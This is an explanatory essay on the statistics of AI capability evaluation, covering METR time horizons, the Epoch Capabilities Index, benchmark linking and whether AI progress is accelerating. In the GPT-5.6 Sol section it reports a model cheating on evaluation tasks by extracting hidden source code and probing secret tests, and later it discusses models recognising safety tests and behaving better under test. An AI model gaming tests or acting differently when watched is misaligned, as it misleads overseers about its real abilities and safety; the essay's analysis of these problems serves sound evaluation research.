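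METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. If a curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of success and it succeeds only 90% of the time, the failures greatly reduce the likelihood. The fitting procedure therefore chooses a flatter curve, which predicts more failures on short tasks but also crosses 50% at a longer task length. After Barry removed the failures, a steeper curve fitted best, and it crossed 50% at nine hours.

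Among the models in METR's series, only Opus 4.6 showed a substantial fall of this kind. It was closest to the limit of the suite, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there was little data from long tasks to constrain the curve. The test still shows that making a strong model more reliable on easy tasks, with no other change, could shorten its published horizon.

The 80% horizon moved the other way in the same test, almost doubling to more than two hours. The formula is

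80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Here β applies to natural logarithms, so a value of 1 corresponds to 0.69 in the base-2 formula given earlier. Barry's results imply a β of about 0.6 for Opus 4.6. The model's 50% horizon, h, is 719 minutes, so its 80% horizon is 719 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 71 minutes. If β were 1, the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of three hours.

### Other curves

Barry fitted about ten alternatives to METR's curve. Some cap a model's chance of success at 99.5%, or use curves that allow for more failures on easy tasks. Others assume no particular shape and follow local averages of the data. For Opus 4.6, the horizons from the reasonable alternatives vary by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Most gave a shorter 50% horizon than METR's curve, by up to 35%, and many gave a longer 80% horizon.

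The bias can also lower a model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but received a horizon of only 59 minutes. It solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and those failures pulled the whole curve down.

To compare curves, Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. METR's separate slopes apparently added more noise than information. With a shared slope, Opus 4.6's horizon is about 8.4 hours, 30% below the official value. The better predictions are an argument for this lower figure.

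Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen confirmed that the shared slope predicts better on 11 of 12 measures. They improved the predictions further by letting task difficulty rise unevenly with length, because it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. On their analysis, going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

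The 80% horizon also depends on whether it is defined for a task of average difficulty for its length or for a task picked at random among those of the same length. Random tasks include some very hard ones, which lower the success rate. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian re-analysis, estimates Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty but less than one minute on random tasks. METR's original figure was about 15 minutes.

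The post first claimed that METR's method assumed tasks of average difficulty and so overstated 80% horizons about tenfold. METR researchers replied that their curve is fitted to all tasks of a given length, easy and hard, which makes it closer to the second definition. The post's author agreed that the post had misdescribed the method, but the estimates still differed. For a model that one of the researchers took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the re-analysis gave 110 minutes or 5 minutes, depending on the definition, while METR gave 42 minutes.

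Barry's own Bayesian model, also for random tasks, gave 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent leading models. He suspected that the other analysis had treated errors in the recorded task lengths as real differences in difficulty. That is plausible, but he had only skimmed the code. Until someone settles the point, an 80% horizon is too uncertain to use for deciding how long a task one can safely give a model.

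### Private tasks only

About 15% of the tasks in the suite are public, so models could have seen them in training. Barry recalculated the horizons without them. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10% in either direction, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of the fall came from five machine-learning research tasks in METR's suite, which are taken from the RE-Bench benchmark. On four of them, the older Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimisation tasks elsewhere. Barry therefore thinks the scores are genuine.

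All five of these tasks are public, so if he is right, removing the public tasks also removes a kind of work the model excels at. The private-only figure would then measure something different, rather than the same thing more cleanly. Under either explanation, the result shows that only a few tasks determine a leading model's horizon.

After a few attempts at a task, running it again adds little information, while a new task can add a lot. If repeated attempts were independent, as METR's standard fit assumes, all of a model's attempts at a task should have the same outcome in about 60% of cases. Fithian and Nguyen found that they did in 83%.

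### Errors in the length of tasks

METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exact. Barry estimated the error in these times by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing experts' estimates with measured times. About 80% of individual timed attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. Averaging four successful attempts reduces the factor of three to about 1.6, but most of the longest tasks in the suite have only an estimate.

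Random errors in recorded task lengths can bias the horizon upward. Tasks whose lengths were overestimated are more likely to be among the longest on record, so the longest tasks are probably shorter on average than recorded. A model that solves them is then credited with longer tasks than it completed.

Barry tried two corrections. The simpler one treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, and he took this as a sign that the high values were not caused by grossly overestimating the length of a few long tasks. This check is weaker than it seems, because with task lengths capped at eight hours, any horizon above that is beyond the data and depends entirely on the shape of the curve.

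The other correction, SIMEX, adds more random error to the task lengths and refits the curve. Barry repeated this with different amounts of error to see how the horizon changed, then extrapolated back to estimate the horizon with no error. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6 in hours. The unadjusted values for the last three curves are calculated from the percentage changes he reports.

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, adjusted for error | Private tasks, adjusted for error |
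|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes (METR's method) | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, success limited to 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Weibull (borrowed from survival analysis) | 11.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

The curves agree much better after the adjustment, which suggests that part of their disagreement came from errors in task length. The adjustment is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much error as he believes the data already contain, the horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes more than doubled. He can't rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

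Other reasonable changes raise the horizons. METR ignores the times of people who failed a task, even though a failed five-hour attempt suggests that the task takes longer than five hours. ErnestScribbler found that including these attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. METR also averages successful times with the geometric mean. One of its researchers estimates in a METR article that the ordinary mean would be about 25% higher.

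### Do the differences matter if the margins are wide?

Barry responds to most of this by arguing that reasonable analysis choices generally produce estimates inside METR's 95% intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. He considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis, and the intervals already account for task selection. METR researchers have openly acknowledged how wide the intervals are, and one wrote that he had "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

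This is a good reply to anyone who treats 12 hours as a precise measurement, but it works less well for comparisons between models. All models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises all their horizons together, and the ratio of two models' horizons is somewhat less uncertain than their separate intervals suggest. An analysis choice that affects only the strongest models changes that ratio directly, so it can distort the trend even if the change falls well within each model's interval.

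Fithian and Nguyen's curves did, however, move some horizons outside METR's intervals, mainly for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, a range where the suite has plenty of tasks. METR's intervals reflect how the result would vary with other tasks, but don't account for the possibility that its curve has the wrong shape.

Revising one model's horizon changes the estimated doubling time less when the series is longer. Suppose a series runs from a 4-minute horizon to a 12-hour one, and the analyst lowers only the last value by 36%, as the adjustment for task length does to Opus 4.6. The series loses 0.64 of its 7.5 doublings, and the doubling time between the two models becomes 9% longer. If the series starts at two hours instead, it has only 2.6 doublings, and the doubling time becomes 33% longer. Estimates of the long-run rate of progress are therefore much more robust than any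 claim that progress has recently sped up. The Bayesian re-analysis supports the robustness of the long-run rate, with a doubling time of 4.3 months, almost the same as METR's version 1.1 figure for models since 2023.

Forecasts are more sensitive to the choice of analysis. The re-analysis fitted both steady exponential growth and accelerating growth to the version 1.1 data, and neither fitted clearly better. Models are projected to reach a one-month horizon in September 2028 if growth is steady and in November 2027 if it accelerates. For a 125-year horizon, the projected dates are July 2032 and December 2029, respectively.

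All these sensitivities increase as a test approaches saturation, because the 50% point then depends on a few long tasks whose lengths are uncertain. If the 50% point lies beyond those tasks, it also depends on the analyst's choice of curve. A small error in the slope also moves a distant 50% point further than a near one, as the penalty did.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

The largest disagreement came from deciding what counts as a success. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests checked.

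METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that Sol's time horizon was about level with Opus 4.6's under the standard rule. The most generous rule made Sol's horizon more than 20 times as long, nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

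To see how the gap can get so large, suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and tries to cheat in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester drops those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. If its curve passes through that rate at 16 hours and is as flat as Opus 4.6's, its horizon is 4, 16 or 66 hours, respectively.

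Each of the three rules introduces a bias. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first. The score then reflects both ability and willingness to follow the task's rules, so a later model with the same ability could get a longer horizon just by cheating less. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, although finding the exploit may have taken skill.

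Dropping the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on similar ones where it didn't. Models may cheat more when they are stuck, in which case the remaining attempts are the ones that were going well. For Sol, this rule also left no data on several of the long tasks that METR needed most, which is why the upper limit is as high as 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

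The problem had started to appear with an earlier model. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an article by Smith labelled as AI-generated, gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if exploits count. If those figures are right, the choice of rule changed the horizon by a factor of 2.3 for GPT-5.4 and at least 24 for Sol. A series that always counts cheating as failure uses the same rule throughout, but the rule affects some models far more than others. The results also depend on detection, because any cheating that METR misses still counts as success. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and then several people review them.

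METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It considers the suite unreliable beyond 16 hours. Two of the numbers are far above that, and the interval for the third extends well past it. METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgment may well be correct, but because it relies partly on the trend, it can't also serve as independent evidence that the trend continued.

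Further analysis of these runs can't show what Sol would have done without the shortcuts. METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also influence how often models cheat. To learn more, METR would have to close the loopholes or change the instructions and rerun the model, which would change the protocol.

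## The Epoch Capabilities Index: putting many tests on one scale

When METR could not get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, it judged the model partly by its scores on other benchmarks. Analysts can do this systematically by combining many tests into one index, so no single test has to last for years. They can replace old tests with new ones as long as enough models take both, because the overlapping results let them estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works this way. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

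### Estimating ability and difficulty together

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They predict the score of a model m on a benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The slope is steep when a test's questions are all about equally hard.

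The table uses three capability estimates from Ho and colleagues and two invented tests. Both tests have a slope of 4, and their difficulties are 1.6 and 2.5.

| Model | Capability | Score on easier test | Score on harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 50.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 87.7% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 98.5% | 64.6% |

Progress seems to slow down on the easier test and speed up on the harder one, although the two steps in capability are nearly the same size (0.49 and 0.56).

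In practice, analysts have to work out the capabilities from the scores. Suppose that GPT-4 took only the easier test, GPT-5 took only the harder one and GPT-4.5 took both. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the analysts already know the slopes. Dividing the log-odds of a score, ln(s/(1 − s)), by the slope gives the distance between the model and the test.

GPT-4 scored 50% on the easier test, so it is level with that test. GPT-4.5 scored 87.7% on the same test, which has log-odds of 1.96 and puts the model 0.49 above it. GPT-4.5 also scored 16.2% on the harder test, which puts it 0.41 below that one, so the harder test is 0.90 above the easier one. GPT-5 scored 64.6% on the harder test, which puts it 0.15 above that test and 1.05 above GPT-4, even though GPT-4 and GPT-5 had no test in common.

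GPT-4.5 is the anchor here, so an error in its scores changes the estimated gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If GPT-4.5 had scored 10% on the harder test instead of 16.2% because of a worse harness, GPT-5's estimated lead over GPT-4 would have been 1.19 units instead of 1.05. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so a 6-point error on one test would have added about three months of apparent progress.

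The real data contain many more anchors. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

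### Why old scores move

The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does halving them all while doubling every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so one unit of capability is one unit of log-odds on WinoGrande. This choice affects the number of units gained per year but not the ratio between two rates of progress.

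New data can change the estimates for old models that nobody has tested again. When a new model takes a test, its result alters the estimated difficulty of that test, which alters the estimated capability of every other model that took it. The difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest tests. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of these tests because few models have done well on them yet.

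The ECI applies the method to continuously updated data and uses a different scale. The relative size of some gaps between models has also changed, which a change of scale alone can't cause. In the study, the gap between OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 is about half as large as the gap between o1 and o3 (0.12 and 0.23 units). In a later table from Epoch AI, the first gap is larger than the second (6.0 and 4.4 points). The study listed these models at high reasoning effort, so different settings may explain part of the change. An ECI score therefore needs the date of the edition it came from, much like a METR horizon.

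The overall trend is more stable than the individual scores. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the model 100 times, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Anchoring the scale to a different benchmark made little difference. A straight line with a floor and a ceiling fitted about as well as the S-shaped curve, so the data can't show which shape is right.

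An index also depends on the protocols of its tests. Epoch runs some of the benchmarks itself with a consistent setup, but many results come from outside sources that use different harnesses for different models. When a model had results under several settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest. Any improvement in harnesses will therefore appear partly as a gain in capability, as with METR's horizons.

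A single number also hides differences between kinds of skill. Claude models did better than the method predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Adding more coding tests would therefore raise Claude's position. Even splitting one benchmark in two would double its weight.

Developers might also train their models for the best-known tests. To check, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which a leading developer had published a score with benchmarks on which none had. Measured capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to about eleven weeks of progress, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

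### Linking two versions of one test

The simplest link between two versions of a test is a straight line through the scores of the models that took both. METR listed both horizons for seven models when it moved to version 1.1 of its task suite in January 2026. Taking base-2 logarithms of the horizons in minutes and regressing the new on the old gives

log₂(new) = 1.26 × log₂(old) − 1.53

The slope is 1.26, so each doubling on the old scale becomes 1.26 doublings on the new one. If the revision had changed every horizon by the same percentage, the slope would be 1. The two versions agree at about 58 minutes. The new version tends to give shorter horizons below that point and longer ones above it.

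A stretched scale makes progress look faster. METR's doubling time for models released since 2023 was 165 days in version 1, and dividing that by the slope of 1.26 gives 131 days, the figure METR reported for version 1.1. This match is a check that the numbers are consistent, but it doesn't confirm the new trend, because both calculations use the same horizons. The exact match is also partly luck, because without the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the slope is 1.18 and the predicted doubling time is 140 days.

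The line accounts for 98% of the variation in the new horizons, but it predicts the horizons of individual models poorly. It gives 439 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, for which METR measured 320, and 173 minutes for GPT-5, for which METR measured 214.

### Costa's audit

Costa fitted the same kind of link to seven models and found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. Applying that interval to METR's 165 days gives a doubling time of 119 to 162 days. Costa took the newer horizons from METR's website in August, after METR's March correction had lowered those of recent models, which may be why this slope is smaller than 1.26.

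The audit began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones. Costa collected data on 62 models but could not relate the resources used to build them to their capabilities. Estimates of training computation existed for 43 models and METR horizons for 26, but only seven had both. None of the 35 open-weight models had a METR horizon. METR's time-horizon series also supplied 52 of the 71 main quantitative results in the collection, so a single flaw in METR's procedure could affect most of the evidence. Costa chose the models for this purpose, so these proportions describe only the collection, not the whole field.

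An index can partly fill such gaps, because open-weight models take many of the same tests as closed ones. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts METR's horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85), with the formula

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

At 0.55 units a year, this implies that horizons double about every four months. But a horizon calculated from this formula is a prediction, so it can't independently confirm the index.

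Costa also shows that the slope of a link can depend on how the analyst expresses the scores. For the six models tested on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.976 using log-odds, 1.312 using plain percentages and 1.984 using logarithms of the percentages.

Suppose one model scores 70% on an old test and 40% on a new one, while a stronger model scores 90% and 72%. The gap between the models grows from 20 points to 32, a slope of 1.6. In log-odds, the gap is 1.35 on both tests, so the slope is 1. If the stronger model came out a year after the weaker one, an analyst who switched tests and used percentages would conclude that progress was 60% faster on the new test. An analyst using log-odds would see no difference. Log-odds are a sensible choice for scores that can't go above 100%, but not necessarily the correct one. MMLU-Pro also has different questions from MMLU,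 offers more answer options and requires more reasoning, so no formula can make the two tests equivalent.

These links are weak because they rest on few shared models. Costa calculates that with six or seven models, an analyst has an 80% chance of detecting a stretch only if it is about 25% or more. To detect a 10% stretch as reliably, the analyst would need 23 models for the MMLU link and 31 for METR's, more than twice as many as METR re-estimated for version 1.1. A 10% error matters because it would turn a doubling time of 165 days into 150.

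Analysts can reduce those numbers by choosing anchors well. The uncertainty in a slope is inversely proportional to the spread of the models' scores but only to the square root of the number of models, so doubling the spread helps as much as testing four times as many models. The two GPT-4 versions in METR's data, with horizons below 10 minutes, help pin down the slope far more than another model near the one-hour mark would. Analysts still need a few models in the middle to check that the relationship is linear.

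### Item response theory and fixed anchors

Ho and colleagues adapted their formula from item response theory, the standard statistical framework for tests like NAEP's. In that theory, the same kind of curve gives the chance that a test-taker answers an individual question (item) correctly, rather than a total score. Item-level data would remove the problem of splitting a benchmark in two and let analysts find individual questions with unusual results, perhaps because the answers have leaked. Ho and colleagues used total scores because only total scores are published for many benchmarks.

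Item response theory works best with many test-takers who differ from one another, and AI evaluations rarely have them. In simulations by Han Jiang and colleagues, which Costa cites, question estimates and rankings became unstable when there were few models, when the models came in clusters, or when their abilities did not follow a bell-shaped distribution. Real collections of models often have all three problems. For example, several models may be variants of one system. Variants tend to make the same mistakes, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated models.

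Re-estimating everything whenever new data arrive also changes old scores. Eliya Habba and colleagues propose *fixed-parameter calibration*, in which analysts estimate the difficulties of a set of anchor questions once and hold them constant. They place new questions and models on the scale by comparing them with the anchors. This is cheaper because analysts don't have to run every test on new models, and the scale doesn't change as more tests are added.

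The weakness of fixing the anchors' difficulty is that any change in the anchors looks like a change in the models. Suppose leaked answers raise a model's score from 50% to 60% on an anchor test with a slope of 4. The model's estimated capability will be 0.10 units too high, or about ten weeks of progress. Analysts can reduce this error by using many anchors and watching for any that drift away from the rest.

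Neither approach keeps the harness or the budget constant. Costa points to an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, in which CAISI combined item response theory with a fixed harness and fixed token budgets.

### Has progress sped up?

An index is useful for this question because it can follow models across many generations of tests. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 (0.69 units a year) as before (0.35). Epoch AI later found an acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, and linked it to reasoning models.

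Ho and colleagues also tested their detector on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months. But when the simulated rate had not changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. An analyst who gave an acceleration a 20% chance beforehand should therefore raise that to only about 40% after the detector reports one, even if the detector never missed a real one. The detector also chose the date of the change from the data, which makes it easier to find a change by chance.

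### Anthropic's rate of progress

In November 2026, an estimate of this kind became important to the debate over whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an 11-week investigation in which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to the passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

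Anthropic had recently given a lower figure, 1.7, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document that describes the model and its test results. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its own estimate was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic had finished training three of these between July and October.

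The added models also help distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could also fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate. In that case, later models should have lowered the estimate. For example, if an index normally rises by 1 point a month but jumps by an extra 5 points in the sixth month, its average rise is 1.6 points a month after nine months but only 1.4 after twelve. METR's estimate instead rose from 1.7 to 1.9, which favours a lasting acceleration. The evidence is weaker than thezvi suggests, though, because the rise is small compared with the margin of error and depends on a few models from one company.

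Mixing released and unreleased models can also distort a trend if analysts date them differently. Suppose a company progresses steadily and always releases its models two months after training them. If analysts date the older models by their release and the newest one by the end of its training, the newest will appear two months ahead of schedule. Over a year, progress will seem 17% faster. An error of that size could explain the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 but not the whole acceleration.

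Other choices changed the result more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. The estimate may have fallen because Anthropic was catching up with its competitors, which would make its progress accelerate more than the industry's. Adding other companies' results can also change the estimated difficulty of the tests, and therefore the distances between Anthropic's models.

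METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. That conclusion covers only well-defined tasks. Infobae lists two of METR's reasons why the index might exaggerate the acceleration: it measures tasks with easily checked answers, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

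The index can't show why progress sped up. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but with great uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight because respondents had put little effort into them, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

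The difference between 1.4, 1.7 and 1.9 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches it when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, believes Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has told investors that it may cross it soon. All three estimates are below 2, but METR's interval extends well above it, and the result also depends on which earlier period counts as the fastest.

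Outsiders can't settle the matter by repeating the analysis with other models or another baseline. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other companies go faster.

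## Should evaluators keep one fixed protocol?

NAEP, METR and Epoch AI all changed a protocol partway through a series, and each change made the trend harder to interpret. An evaluator whose test is becoming outdated can keep it, revise it, or run the old and new versions together for a time and publish how their scores relate.

### Freezing the protocol

If the protocol never changes, a change in score can't come from a change in method. NAEP's long-term series keeps a nearly fixed protocol for testing schoolchildren, and ARC Prize's Standard harness applies the same idea to AI models. AISI takes a similar approach with a suite of narrow hacking tasks, each labelled with the time a human expert would need, and reports the token budget with the trend. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% time horizon on hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, "given a 2.5M token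 limit", according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Freezing the protocol also removes decisions that could bias the results. To revise a protocol, evaluators must choose which tasks to drop and which settings to change, and those who have already seen the scores may prefer choices that produce the trend they expect.

A frozen test can remain useful after the best models solve nearly all of it. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping such tests as a guardrail, because a new model version that fails them has lost an ability its predecessor had.

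Evaluators can't keep everything fixed, because companies change the services that the protocol depends on. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that Claude models from 4.7 onwards reject any request that sets the temperature to a non-default value, so a protocol that has always used a temperature of zero can't run unchanged on them. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its hosted evaluation tools, including the graders.

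### Revising it

A fixed test becomes less useful as its answers leak and the best scores approach the maximum. *EPC* (2026) cites an audit of 26 AI benchmarks that gave them a median longevity score of 5 out of 100. This score is a rating, not a measured lifetime, but SWE-bench's history is consistent with it. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified within about two years of helping to create it, and dropped the replacement five months later.

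AISI found that a fixed token budget can also underestimate what AI agents can do, "especially for newer models". One reason is that longer tasks need far more tokens. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. A limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore begins to cut agents off at tasks of roughly an hour, however capable they are. On one AISI hacking task that takes an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a series of evaluations with a smaller fixed budget would have recorded zero for every model.

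Defenders of a frozen protocol can argue that the low score is correct because it shows what a model achieves with that budget. This is a fair argument for users limited to that budget, but not for people who want to know what the model is capable of. The argument also doesn't address leaked questions.

Revising a protocol can also mislead readers about the trend. METR's version 1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by more than a month. If METR had not remeasured any old models, readers could have mistaken part of that change for faster progress.

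### Running both for a time

METR measured some models with both its old and new protocols. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports the two sets of estimates under separate names, with the data for both. Measuring the same models both ways lets evaluators replace outdated tasks and still show how much the replacement changed the results.

The overlap has to take place while the old test still works, because a model that scores 99% on the old version provides almost no information about how the two scales relate. If the old answers have leaked and one anchor model has memorised many of them while another has not, the first will lose more points on the new test, and that loss will show up in the link as a difference in difficulty.

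Errors also accumulate over several revisions. If each link between consecutive versions has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the connection between the first version and the fifth has a standard error of 4 points, because it passes through four links. A frozen series has no linking error, so it is worth keeping a small one running while it can still distinguish between models.

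Double-running also reduces capacity for new measurements. METR measures some models late and skips others because its capacity is limited. A fixed protocol is enough for a single comparison between two current models, but for a public series meant to last several years, an overlap is the only one of the three approaches that measures the effect of a change.

### The same procedure or equally good elicitation

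"Fixed" can mean two things, which the arguments above don't distinguish. An evaluator can keep the procedure constant by giving every model the same prompts, tools and budget, or try to keep the quality of elicitation constant by bringing every model equally close to its best performance. The two approaches can produce very different trends.

Suppose a fixed harness gets an older model to 90% of its best possible score but a newer model to only 70% of its own, because the prompts were written when the older model was current. If evaluators tune the harness separately for each model, both reach 90%.

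| | Best possible score | Same harness for both | Harness tuned for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| Newer model | 60 | 42 | 54 |
| Improvement | 20 | 6 | 18 |

The fixed procedure misses most of the improvement, while eliciting both models equally well captures nearly all of it. But nobody knows a real model's best possible score, so evaluators can't check that two models are both at 90% of it. Spending the same number of hours on each model doesn't guarantee this, since testers may find the right prompts quickly for one model and never find them for another. Testers can keep tuning until further changes stop helping, but that shows only that they have exhausted the methods they know.

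Evaluators can report results under both a fixed protocol and an updated one. AISI tested seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. If Opus 4.6 gained the full 59%, it would average 15.6 steps. Comparing that figure with GPT-4o's 1.7 would mistake the 5.8 steps gained from the larger budget for progress between models.

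Older models need the larger token budget too, because both older and newer models did substantially better when AISI tried 50 million tokens on its hacking tests. But rerunning an old model with new methods estimates what it could have done all along, while the original result estimates what people could get from it when it came out.

### Safety tests

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that 24 of 37 open-weight models could tell test conditions from normal use better than chance. They also found that presenting requests as hypothetical lowered outright refusals by 5.8 points.

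Models' ability to recognise tests weakens the case for freezing a safety test. If later models recognise the frozen test more often, their rate of harmful answers can fall without any change in how they treat real users. Evaluators can check for this by also running a private set of new requests, with the same definition of harm and the same kinds of request. If harmful answers fall only on the frozen set, familiarity is a likely cause. If they fall on both sets, recognition is still possible, because a model can identify a test it has never seen.

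Constant effort can also be the wrong aim. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know the worst it could do in the hands of a determined attacker. Suppose a red team has always spent 20 hours on each model, and the newest one withstands 20 hours of attacks but would fail after 200. The series would show an improvement, but the model would still be unsafe against an attacker with a month to spare. For the release decision, the evaluator should use the strongest attack anyone can find, even if nobody tried as hard against last year's model.

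Equal effort is the right choice when the question is instead whether the developer's safeguards are getting better. Even then, the evaluator can update the attacks, because using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison (see the discussion of attack success rates).

### What government institutes do

CAISI fixed some settings and let the developer guide others when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It used one harness for all agent tasks and set token budgets of 500,000 weighted tokens for SWE-bench Verified and 1 million for two other tests. It followed DeepSeek's recommendations for temperature, context length and the system prompt. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model correctly.

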